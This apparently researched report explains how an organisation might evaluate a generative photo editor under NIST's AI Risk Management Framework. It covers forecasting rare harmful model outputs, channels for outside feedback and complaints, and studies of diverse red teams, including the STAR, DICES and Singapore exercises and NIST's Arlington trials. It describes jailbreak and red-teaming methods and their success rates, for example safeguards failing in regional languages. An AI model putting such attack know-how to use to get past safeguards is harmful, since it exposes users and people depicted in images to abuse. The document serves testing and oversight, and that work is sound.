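After release, Pellam could follow another of NIST's suggestions and have people label a sample of real traffic to estimate how common denigrating content is. A random sample, like a field test, would probably miss rare abuse, so Pellam would do better to label a larger share of the edits its filters flag and a small random share of the rest, then weight the two groups to correct for the different sampling rates.

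### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures across far more requests than a test includes. Most tests record only whether a request produced a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each request is to produce one, even if it never has. A request with a one-in-a-million chance and a request with a one-in-100 chance may both produce no harmful replies in testing, but the second is 10,000 times more likely to produce one each time it is sent.

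They then look at how the risk of the most dangerous request grows with the number of requests. Some invented figures show the pattern they rely on:

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one succeeds on a single try | How Pellam knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
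| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

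Extending the line assumes that requests in actual use come from the same mix as those in the test, and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the actual result. The share was 86% for misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

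A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, though many of the errors concerned tiny probabilities, where a miss of that size may make little practical difference. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

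In most of the tests, the researchers also calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which didn't require generating thousands of replies. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies per request and checked each for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

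Pellam probably couldn't use the shortcut, because there is no single abusive picture whose probability it could look up. It would have to edit the same photograph repeatedly, and measuring a chance of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of edits for each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method for language models that needs fewer samples. The method is to create an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then use it to estimate how rarely the original would produce them. Applying this to the photo editor would mean generating sexual images in bulk, so Pellam would again need consenting adults as test subjects.

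Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their requests or adapt to the model's answers, and a later study suggests that their method can fail on natural data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven language models they tested. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but consistently low forecasts could make models seem safer than they are.

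Their explanation is that a small test can miss an entire kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. The straight line then describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its common failures better predict its rare ones. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world. Without such training, Pellam's forecast would cover only the kinds of request in its test, and Pellam would need a new forecast whenever a new trick for getting past the editor began to spread.

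## What the NIST framework asks for on feedback from inside and outside the organisation

Tests and forecasts cover only the kinds of request somebody thought to include. People who didn't build the photo editor may think of others. Fourteen subcategories of NIST's Framework deal with getting and using their views, and NIST's Generative AI Profile adds suggested actions under ten of these. In an action's code, such as MS-1.3-002, the letters stand for the function (here "measure"), the middle number is the subcategory, and the last number is the action's place in the list.

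| Subcategory | Whose input | When | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.1 | A diverse team | Throughout the life cycle | It informs decisions about risk |
| MAP 1.2 | People from several disciplines and demographic groups | While working out the system's purpose and setting | The organisation documents who took part |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Internal experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors, plus outsiders "as necessary" | At regular assessments | It supports the assessments and updates |
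| GOVERN 5.1 | People outside the team | No set time | The organisation collects, considers, prioritises and integrates it |
| GOVERN 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | The team builds it into the system after someone has adjudicated it |
| MAP 5.1 | People outside the team, alongside other evidence | While estimating impacts | It helps to set the likelihood and magnitude of each impact |
| MAP 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | Staff integrate what it reveals about impacts, including unexpected ones |
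| MEASURE 3.3 | End users and affected communities | When they have a problem or dispute an outcome | It enters the evaluation metrics |
| MEASURE 4.1 to 4.3 | Domain experts, users and other AI actors | In deployment and across the life cycle | It shows whether the measurements hold up in real use |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Users and other relevant AI actors | After deployment | The organisation evaluates it and offers a route for appeals |
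| MANAGE 4.2 | Interested parties | Regularly | It contributes to improvements in updates |
| MANAGE 4.3 | None: information flows the other way | After incidents and errors | The organisation informs AI actors, including affected communities |

### Feedback from colleagues

In GOVERN 3.1, NIST's examples of diversity are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. NIST reasons that people in a diverse team share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which makes problems easier to spot. If everyone on Pellam's team assumes that users mostly upload pictures of themselves, nobody may mention that a user could upload a picture of a colleague to remove the colleague's clothes. A team member whose own pictures were once shared around her school would probably question that assumption. But the team only has to inform decisions, so Pellam's head of product could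 listen to her and still overrule her.

MAP 1.2 applies to an earlier stage, when an organisation works out what the system is for and where people will use it. In MP-1.2-001, NIST suggests that organisations "establish and empower" interdisciplinary teams whose members differ in lived experience, among other things. In MP-1.2-002, it suggests that participants in feedback exercises represent the varied people who will use the system. This is sensible for the problem of lightened skin, which affects users. It would not help the colleague, because a group that perfectly represented Pellam's users might include nobody who had been the target of an abusive edit.

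Under MS-1.3-003, an action in MEASURE 1.3, the organisation verifies that the people running a feedback exercise aren't directly involved in developing the same model. An engineer from Pellam's text assistant could test the photo editor, even if she reports to the same manager as its developers and gets the same bonus for an on-time launch. The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the Framework, goes further. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, it suggests examining whether testers and overseers have enough independence, standing and resources, and what incentives testers have to find risks, which would bring the engineer's bonus to light.

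NIST suggests in GV-2.1-005 that organisations protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or creating a well-substantiated risk to public safety. An employee who thinks that the editor will humiliate a few people every day might not qualify, because such harm may not count as a risk to public safety. Pellam could extend the protection to reports of severe harm to individuals.

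### Feedback from people outside the team

GOVERN 5.1 is the broadest of the provisions on outside feedback, but "outside" means outside the team that developed or deployed the system. Pellam's accountants and lawyers would both count. A company that asked only its own staff could therefore claim to have followed the subcategory, though NIST also refers to impacts on society, and accountants are unlikely to know much about those.

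NIST's first suggested action, GV-5.1-001, is to set aside time and resources for outreach, feedback and recourse (a way for people to have a wrong put right). For Pellam, this might mean two full-time staff, a reporting form that works without an account, and enough moderators to answer within a day. In a passage of the Framework reproduced in the AGORA database, NIST expects broader input to improve evaluations "when properly resourced". An unread inbox would be worse than none, because a person who reports an abusive picture to it may wait for an answer instead of seeking help elsewhere.

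In GOVERN 5.2, NIST asks the team to regularly incorporate "adjudicated feedback" from relevant AI actors into the system's design. "Adjudicated" presumably means somebody has weighed the feedback and decided what to accept. The team therefore doesn't have to act on every complaint, some of which may be malicious. But the subcategory doesn't specify who adjudicates, so the team that built the editor could also judge the complaints about it.

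It is also unclear whose feedback GOVERN 5.2 covers. NIST takes its definition of AI actors from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines them as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". A woman who learns that a stranger has edited her photograph would not meet that definition. But MANAGE 4.3 refers to "relevant AI Actors, including affected communities", and NIST lists affected individuals and communities among the AI actors for many of its suggested actions. This broader reading, which includes affected people, fits the purpose of the text better. Pellam should adopt it, because otherwise the people with most to lose would have a right to complain under one subcategory but no part in the redesign under another.

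MAP 5.1 lists outside feedback as one possible basis for the estimates in an impact assessment. MAP 5.2 requires "practices and personnel" for regular contact, so this should be part of someone's job at Pellam. In MP-5.1-004, NIST suggests that organisations use their risk estimates to decide which feedback exercises to run first. That is reasonable when the estimates are good, but if Pellam has badly underestimated a risk, it will also be slow to ask the people who could correct the mistake.

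Under MS-1.3-001, Pellam would define the groups it wants to hear from, such as demographic groups, subject experts, or people with different levels of experience with generative AI. Under MS-1.3-002, it would then consult representatives of those groups in its red teaming, impact assessments and other evaluations. Pellam might choose teenagers, teachers, photographers with dark-skinned clients, and organisations that support victims of image abuse. Choosing the groups in advance helps because a company that recruits whoever answers an advertisement may not notice who is missing.

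### Complaints and appeals

MEASURE 3.3 calls for processes through which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and for the results to be included in the system's evaluation metrics. The Playbook, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, explains that developers and deployers may be unable to see many of a system's effects unless the people who experience them speak up. For example, Pellam's logs record that a user changed a dress in a photograph, but not what happened in the office the next morning.

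NIST's suggested impact assessment of generated content, MS-3.3-001, falls under this subcategory and should consider how the content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups. The same fake picture can have very different consequences for different people. An employee of a large firm can go to a personnel department, but a freelancer may lose the client. A woman whose family would blame her for the picture has more to fear than one whose family would be angry on her behalf, and someone who can't afford a lawyer has fewer ways to get it taken down. Pellam's staff may not know about all these differences, which is a good reason to do the assessment with the people who complain.

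In action MS-3.3-005, NIST suggests recording feedback through user research, focus groups or community forums. The feedback is mainly about provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, but it also covers content quality and possible bias. NIST also suggests that the organisation find out whether users and affected communities know these feedback channels exist.

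Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose Pellam's editor produces 4 abusive images a day, as its assessment estimated after safeguards, or 28 a week. If half the people shown in them ever find out, and one in ten of those knows about the reporting form, Pellam will receive between one and two complaints a week:

28 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.4

A manager who saw only the complaints might conclude the problem was tiny. If Pellam then advertised the form and awareness rose to 50%, complaints would rise to seven a week without any change in the editor. An evaluation metric based on complaints therefore needs to be accompanied by an estimate of awareness.

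### Checking the measurements and reporting back

The fourth category of the measure function concerns whether an organisation's measurements are meaningful outside the laboratory. In MEASURE 4.1, NIST wants domain experts and end users to help connect measurement methods to the setting where people use the system. Under MEASURE 4.2, organisations use input from experts and other AI actors to check whether the system performs consistently as intended. Under MEASURE 4.3, they record measurable improvements or declines, based on consultation and field data. If Pellam's judge scores pictures only for nudity, a counsellor who works with harassment victims could explain which other edits she sees used against her clients.

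The most useful suggested action in this group is MS-4.2-005, in which NIST asks organisations to verify and document how they incorporated the results of structured public feedback into design, implementation, monitoring and decommissioning, and into the decision whether to release. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether a company considered the results and disagreed or never read them. For systems in use, NIST suggests in MG-2.2-006 using feedback from users, individuals, communities, and AI actors inside and outside the organisation to assess the impact of generated content.

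The three MANAGE subcategories cover feedback after release. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that captures and evaluates input and includes appeals. In MG-4.1-007, NIST adds that the people who monitor reported problems should be able to evaluate them properly and escalate them promptly. MANAGE 4.2 connects regular engagement to improvements in each update, and MG-4.2-001 suggests publishing reports on the feedback received and the changes made. MANAGE 4.3 requires the organisation to communicate with the people an incident has affected. If Pellam sends only an automatic thank-you to someone who reports a picture, it gains data, but that person doesn't learn whether the picture was removed.

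### Why red teaming counts as public feedback

In Appendix A of the Profile, NIST uses "structured public feedback" to cover participatory engagement (focus groups, small user studies and surveys), field testing and red teaming. The grouping can seem odd because a focus group collects people's views, while a red team tries to make a system fail.

NIST doesn't give a reason for the grouping, but it follows a warning that laboratory tests may not carry over to real use. Structured public feedback can help to "calibrate and verify traditional measurement methods". All three practices involve people who know or do things that a fixed dataset doesn't contain. NIST says the quality of red teaming depends on the testers' backgrounds and expertise, and recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and discipline and aware of the culture in which people will use the system. A tester who knows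 which picture would ruin someone's reputation in her town provides a kind of feedback when she uses that knowledge to attack the editor.

Because the grouping includes red teaming by experts alone, a company could hire ten security experts, call the exercise structured public feedback, and never speak to a member of the public. Pellam should therefore report the three methods separately. Its testers can show that the editor will put a woman in underwear, but they can't tell Pellam how she would feel about it or what she would want the company to do.

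NIST also wants organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before using them in governance and decisions. Otherwise, people at a release meeting could focus on a dramatic picture from one determined tester and overlook a survey in which a third of participants described a milder problem.

For all these activities, NIST advises organisations to follow the requirements for research on human subjects and good practice such as informed consent and compensation. It repeats the advice for feedback gathered after release. In MS-2.2-003, it adds that participants should be able to withdraw or revoke their consent to present or future use of their data. It doesn't recommend a payment amount or a particular consent form.

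Pellam needs participants to consent to how it will use their stories, as well as to attending. People in a focus group on image abuse may describe traumatic experiences, so they should know beforehand who will read the notes and whether engineers will turn their stories into test cases. Withdrawal is harder to honour once a story has shaped a prompt that Pellam uses in every test, so the company could record whose story each test case came from and delete the case on request. Payment matters because unpaid sessions favour people with free time, and because support organisations would otherwise subsidise the safety work of a company that profits from the editor.

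### A complaint from someone who never used the editor

Suppose Pellam has released the editor to 5% of its users and will decide in four weeks whether to release it to everyone. Mara, who has no Pellam account, learns that a man at work uploaded her holiday portrait, used the editor to replace her dress with underwear, and posted the result in the office group chat.

She can complain only because Pellam has followed GOVERN 5.1 and paid for a form that works without an account. The first moderator closes her report because Pellam's rules cover only nudity and the picture contains none. She then uses the appeal process that MEASURE 3.3 calls for. A second reviewer, who has more time and can see the original photograph, agrees with her, deletes the picture from Pellam's servers and suspends the man's account, but copies remain on her colleagues' phones.

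Under MANAGE 4.3, Pellam tells Mara what it has done and records the incident. GV-4.3-002 suggests minimum contents for such a record, including the date, a description, the impact and the people affected. Pellam asks Mara separately whether it may use her case in testing. She agrees to a written description but not to the use of her photograph.

Pellam then has to find out whether this was a freak result. The trial group makes about 100,000 edits a day, and a search of two weeks of edits finds 70 similar ones, or 5 a day. If the other users behave in the same way, full release would produce about 100 a day:

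5 × 20 = 100

Pellam's impact assessment had estimated 4 abusive images a day with safeguards in place. Under MAP 5.1, the company corrects the likelihood and notes that the search may have missed some edits. Under MAP 5.2, its liaison officer takes the case to a regular meeting with victim-support organisations, who explain that underwear pictures can be as damaging as nude ones and are harder to get removed. Pellam raises the severity rating too.

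Following MEASURE 1.3, the company next asks people who didn't develop the editor, including two outside specialists, to attack its handling of clothes. They succeed in 60 of 200 attempts with consenting adults' photographs, even though the judge had scored almost all such pictures as harmless. In the terms of MEASURE 4.2, the system isn't performing as intended, and the judge isn't measuring what Pellam thought it was.

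A panel with no stake in the launch accepts Mara's complaint and the test results as grounds for a change, which makes them adjudicated feedback under GOVERN 5.2. The developers disable edits to real people's clothes and retrain the filter. The release committee postpones the full launch by six weeks. It records in its minutes the evidence that changed its decision, as MS-4.2-005 suggests. After launch, Pellam counts new reports of this kind under its MANAGE 4.1 monitoring plan and publishes the number with its next update.

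The suggested action MS-4.2-005 refers to the results of structured exercises. Read literally, it would have covered the new testers' 200 attempts but not Mara's complaint, which prompted them. Pellam could have deleted the picture, thanked her and launched on time. Her complaint reached the release committee because someone at the company decided to search the logs and commission a test.

### What a company can leave out

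The Framework is voluntary, and NIST states that the Framework's actions aren't a checklist and that some organisations may choose among the categories and subcategories. Pellam could therefore adopt the four functions, skip GOVERN 5, and still accurately say it uses the Framework. Anyone who reads such a claim should ask which subcategories the company applied.

Companies that apply MEASURE 1.3 can still avoid consultation. They need to consult outside experts, users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", and each organisation sets its own tolerance. If Pellam accepts up to 5 abusive images a day and estimates that the editor will produce 4, it could conclude that consultation is unnecessary. But Mara's case raised the estimate to about 100, and Pellam would never have learned this without listening to someone outside the company. The condition is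 circular because a company needs a good estimate of the risk to decide whether to consult the people who could provide one.

NIST also sets no minimum number of participants. It wants them to be representative and notes that red teaming by the general public can work better with large groups, but a company could consult only a few satisfied customers without breaking any rule. The framework doesn't require anyone to change a product in response to feedback. Its wording is fairly strong, since feedback that a company must "integrate" or "incorporate" should make some difference, but a company can still launch after documenting that it considered the complaints and judged the benefits to be greater. This is partly defensible because people who give feedback may disagree with each other, and someone has to decide. However, the text gives them no way to challenge the decision except by appealing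 to the same company.

The Profile has no table of suggested actions for GOVERN 3.1, GOVERN 5.2, MEASURE 4.1 or MEASURE 4.3. This is partly because NIST built the Profile around four topics from a public working group (governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure). NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later, and it refers readers to the Playbook's actions, which also apply to generative AI.

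The gap under GOVERN 3.1 is not very serious, because MP-1.2-001 already describes a diverse and empowered team. The substitutes for the guidance missing under GOVERN 5.2 are weaker. MG-3.2-004 suggests that organisations evaluate content that users report and integrate the feedback into updates, but it mentions only users and falls under a subcategory about monitoring pre-trained models. Because generative AI produces so many disputed outputs, Pellam would benefit from advice on adjudicating them, such as who should sit on the panel and how quickly it should rule.

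### The case for flexibility

NIST defends the loose wording on the grounds that organisations of all sizes and in all sectors need flexibility in how they apply the Framework. If every developer had to consult 200 members of affected communities, two people running an app that writes birthday poems could spend more on consultation than the app earns, for little benefit. The same rule might be far too weak for a company whose users make 2 million photo edits a day.

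Industry supports this view. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the US Department of Commerce to praise the Framework's voluntary, non-prescriptive approach, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They argued that the Framework provides a "common language" and lets companies work consistently across jurisdictions, and that many companies have invested heavily in it. The associations represent businesses that would have to pay for stricter duties, so their preference for voluntary ones is unsurprising. Their point about a common language is still a good one, because a customer and a supplier can discuss GOVERN 5.1 without first agreeing on what feedback means.

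The argument from size supports varying duties with risk, as Canada's questionnaire does, but it doesn't justify letting each company decide for itself how much risk warrants consultation. A government can bind its own departments more easily than private companies, but NIST could still recommend that the developer of any system capable of producing sexual images of real people involve affected people before release, whatever the developer's risk tolerance. A small company that ignored the recommendation would face no penalty.

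### Laws that refer to the Framework

A legislature can encourage companies to follow a voluntary text by rewarding those that do, often through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a page on the anonymous website ai-era.pages.dev, reports that safe-harbour provisions in Texas, Colorado and Virginia refer to compliance with the Framework. An anonymous website is weak evidence for a legal claim, so Pellam's lawyers should check the current Texas statute to see whether it refers to the Framework, the Profile or both, and what a company has to prove.

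Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't oblige Pellam to consult anyone, but it would make records valuable, because Pellam might have to persuade a court that it had followed NIST's text. The vague wording would then cause trouble for both sides, because a court would have little guidance in deciding whether consulting three satisfied customers was enough.

Federal agencies may also use the Framework. In a keynote for a summit of the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff described plans for guidance to help them apply it when they carry out instructions from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House. Private customers can more simply write parts of the Framework into their contracts. A newspaper that buys Pellam's editor for its picture desk, for example, could include MEASURE 3.3, which would require Pellam to provide a working complaints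 process.

### What the revision could change

The AI Action Plan's instruction to drop references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change was still in effect in March 2026, when NIST (2026) quoted it in slides about its AI work. By June, NIST had announced in its *AI Risk Management Framework* that a revision was under way, and in August it still described the revision as in progress.

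The trade associations' letter came before these notices. According to ABA Banking Journal, they expected "targeted modifications" and asked the Commerce Department to preserve the core structure and functions. Removing every phrase the Action Plan objects to would be compatible with that request, since the associations did not defend any particular subcategory.

No public draft of the revised Framework seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The draft that NIST (2026) released for comment on November 9 is a separate report on attacks against AI systems and ways to mitigate them. NIST has continued to build on the existing Framework, publishing a concept note in April for a new profile on critical infrastructure. A menu on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last changed on September 30, 2026, still lists both the Framework and the note. This suggests that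 NIST doesn't intend to abandon the Framework, but it gives no indication of the new wording.

The instruction affects the provisions on internal feedback most directly. The heading of GOVERN 3 in NIST's current text gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", which contains all three forbidden terms. GOVERN 3.1 mentions a diverse team and diversity of demographics, and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. None of the provisions on external feedback (GOVERN 5, MAP 5, MEASURE 3.3, MEASURE 4.2 and MANAGE 4) uses these terms or refers to misinformation or climate change.

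NIST could carry out the instruction narrowly or broadly. A narrow edit would replace the heading and delete a few words about demographics, but keep the request for a range of disciplines, experience and expertise. Pellam's team of engineers, lawyers and designers would still satisfy it, even if nobody on the team had ever been a likely target of image abuse. A broad edit might remove all of GOVERN 3, including GOVERN 3.2, which covers roles in overseeing AI systems and is unrelated to the make-up of the workforce. One of the suggested actions under GOVERN 3.2, GV-3.2-004, is to set up user feedback mechanisms with thorough instructions and means of recourse. NIST would have to move GOVERN 3.2 elsewhere to keep it.

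A company can recruit a varied team regardless of the text's wording. But if a safe harbour refers to the Framework without naming a version, the revision could change what a company must show to qualify.

The Profile's position is less certain because the Action Plan names the Framework, and the Profile is a separate publication. In June 2026, NIST announced the revision of the Framework on the same page that still offered the Profile, but gave no similar notice for the Profile. NIST wrote the Profile under the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked, but the Profile stayed on NIST's website after the revocation.

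If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile, the changes would be larger. In MP-5.1-002, NIST asks for an assessment of harms such as misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes, including non-consensual intimate imagery. MP-1.2-001 lists demographic groups and lived experience, and MS-3.3-004 refers to "diverse and inclusive content generation". The suggested actions most relevant to Mara's complaint, GV-5.1-001 and MS-4.2-005, contain none of the terms. The Profile also reproduces MAP 1.2 word for word, so the two documents will no longer match if NIST changes that subcategory only in the Framework.

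## Whether a wider range of participants finds different problems

NIST says in the Generative AI Profile that the quality of red teaming depends on the testers' backgrounds and expertise. This could mean that people from different backgrounds judge the same output differently, that they find failures others miss, or that their input changes the system. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a tester in Manila might get an insulting picture from Pellam's editor that nobody in Boston thought to ask for, but the editor stays the same until an engineer changes it.

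A more varied group may find more problems for reasons other than its variety. A group of 350 people from nine countries will probably find more failures than ten engineers, but that could be because the group is larger or has better instructions. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to compare groups of the same size, with the same time and instructions, that differ only in who belongs to them.

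### Judging the same reply

Most projects that label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe use three to five raters per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more in *DICES Dataset*. In the part they analyse most closely, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and later dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. A larger set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the US and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

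Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a verdict of unsafe. The remaining 104 raters judged the conversation unsafe in 33% of cases. In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. Only the experts said unsafe on 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%.

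The diverse crowd was therefore much more lenient than the experts, but not necessarily because of ethnicity or age. The experts write the rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so their training could explain most of the gap.

Taking a majority vote also discards much of what a varied group can contribute. Suppose 40% of people would call one of Pellam's pictures harmful. A random panel of three would call it harmful by majority about 35% of the time, but a panel of 101 would do so only about 2% of the time. The larger panel measures majority opinion more reliably, so it almost always overrules the 40%. If that 40% includes most of the people who have been targets of image abuse, Pellam needs to see how the panel split as well as its verdict.

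The evidence on particular groups in DICES is harder to use. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. These measures show agreement within each group, not which group was stricter. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some rater characteristics influence safety judgements more than others and that a diverse pool disagrees more, but say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error and badly designed tasks.

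*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment at Google DeepMind, tested the effect of background more directly. The researchers recruited 313 people, of whom 225 attacked a language model and 286 judged the results, producing 8,360 conversations. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group normally judged whether the model had broken the rule, but outsiders also judged some of these conversations.

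Members of the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The combined figure for outsiders is unclear, because the paper gives it as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither can be a simple average, since the outsiders' figure was 41% for both rules, so the figures for the separate rules are a safer guide.

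The nine-point gap on hate speech is good evidence that variety among judges matters, because a thousand more outsiders would only have made the outsiders' 41% figure more precise. However, both kinds of judge rated the same conversation in only 17% of cases, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

Outsiders and members of the targeted group tended to object to different things. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as the idea that everyone from some country is good at maths. Outsiders were more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. A team with only one kind of judge would miss some of these cases.

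Weidinger and colleagues handled such disagreements sensibly. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third judge read both explanations and wrote a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three ratings. For Pellam, a counsellor could explain why an underwear picture might lead to a woman losing her job, and the third judge would have to consider that argument, whereas in a vote the other two judges could simply outvote the counsellor.

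### Finding different failures

The same experiment also tested whether members of a targeted group find failures more often than outsiders do. Members carried out half of the attacks on their group, and outsiders carried out the other half. The researchers expected members to imitate real abuse better, because people tend to know the insults aimed at them, but found no significant difference between members' and outsiders' success rates.

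This counts against a simple version of NIST's claim, but two groups can succeed equally often and still find different failures. The instructions also told every attacker which group to target, which removed one of the most likely advantages of a varied team, that someone will think of a target the others would miss. If Pellam told all its testers to try removing a headscarf from a portrait, their backgrounds might make little difference. Without that instruction, a tester who wears a headscarf would probably be more likely than the others to try it.

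Instructions seem to shape what testers find. In STAR, a program filled in up to five blanks in the instructions for each attack: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, the topic (which testers could choose themselves) and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Weidinger and colleagues then sorted conversations from several sources into 20 themes. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

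| Source of the conversations | Largest theme | Share in that theme | Share about advice and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Help with malicious acts | 21% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and questions about AI training | 18% | 0.4% |
| STAR | Gender and race bias | 25% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary users who flagged a bad reply | Advice and recommendations | 30% | 30% |

Open instructions didn't lead testers to cover a wider range of topics. The crowdworkers and the DEF CON participants could try almost anything they liked, but each group's conversations still clustered around a few themes. The STAR testers concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. None of the three exercises closely matched what ordinary users complained about, although some of those complaints were probably about useless replies rather than harmful ones, and differences in writing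 style may have affected the sorting. Even a varied red team may not find the problems Pellam's customers run into.

The random combinations in the STAR instructions also revealed a failure that separate tests of race and gender would have missed. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one race or one gender than another, but it produced more stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. Better instructions exposed this pattern, but the researchers also needed a varied pool of judges to assess it. They struggled to recruit one and missed their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. They tested only in English and compared their method with older datasets instead of varying one feature at a time.

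### Testing in nine countries

A tester's background matters most clearly with language, because people can't write a convincing request in a language they don't know. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no single organisation could test across so many languages and cultures.

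Nearly 70% of the bias incidents were in regional languages, and 86.1% took only one prompt, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. The second figure suggests that testers needed local knowledge more than skill at tricking a model. The first figure is a share of incidents, not a failure rate. If testers had made 700 of 1,000 attempts in regional languages and 10% of the attempts in each language had produced bias, 70 of the 100 incidents would have been in regional languages even though the models were equally biased in English.

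When IMDA repeated the exercise in 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried instead to get applications to leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* (2026). The organisers concluded that the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Darshini Ramiah of IMDA warned that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language, another script or local slang.

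Both exercises support NIST's claim as far as language is concerned. They can't show how much of the benefit came from cultural background, because the testers differed from an English-speaking team in both language and background. Pellam could separate the two with little extra work by translating its successful English attacks and running them again. Any translated attacks that worked would reveal gaps in the filters. Other problems that local testers found, such as a gesture that is obscene in only one country, would be a better measure of what their background adds.

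### The exercise in Arlington

NIST opened the first round of its own red-teaming trials, in September and October 2024, to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Humane Intelligence then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second round at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Two teams attacked office software from four companies, including a system that generates video. They looked for failures in six risk categories from the Generative AI Profile and assessed how useful the Profile was as a guide to red teaming.

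The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways to break the systems. According to press accounts, the testers also found some of the Profile's categories too loosely defined to use. Kennedy and colleagues wanted to address a broader version of this criticism, that standard lists of harms are too general for a particular setting. For example, a tester can't tell from the category "obscene content" whether an underwear picture counts.

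The full results never came out. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant writes that the testers' report went unpublished in January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month. The Decoder reports that political pressure was the reason, but the date alone doesn't prove it. The companies may have received the findings privately and fixed some of the faults.

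Even a published report might not have revealed much about the effect of the team's variety. Kennedy and colleagues describe the team as broad in background, culture and discipline, but its members qualified by scoring well. *Red Teaming 2*, another post by a participant, describes them working together on the attacks. The 139 findings could owe as much to skill and teamwork as to the mix of people, and there was no comparison group of equally skilled testers with similar backgrounds. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercise, so their conclusion that such events produce meaningful results needs independent support.

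### Three ways of testing the same application

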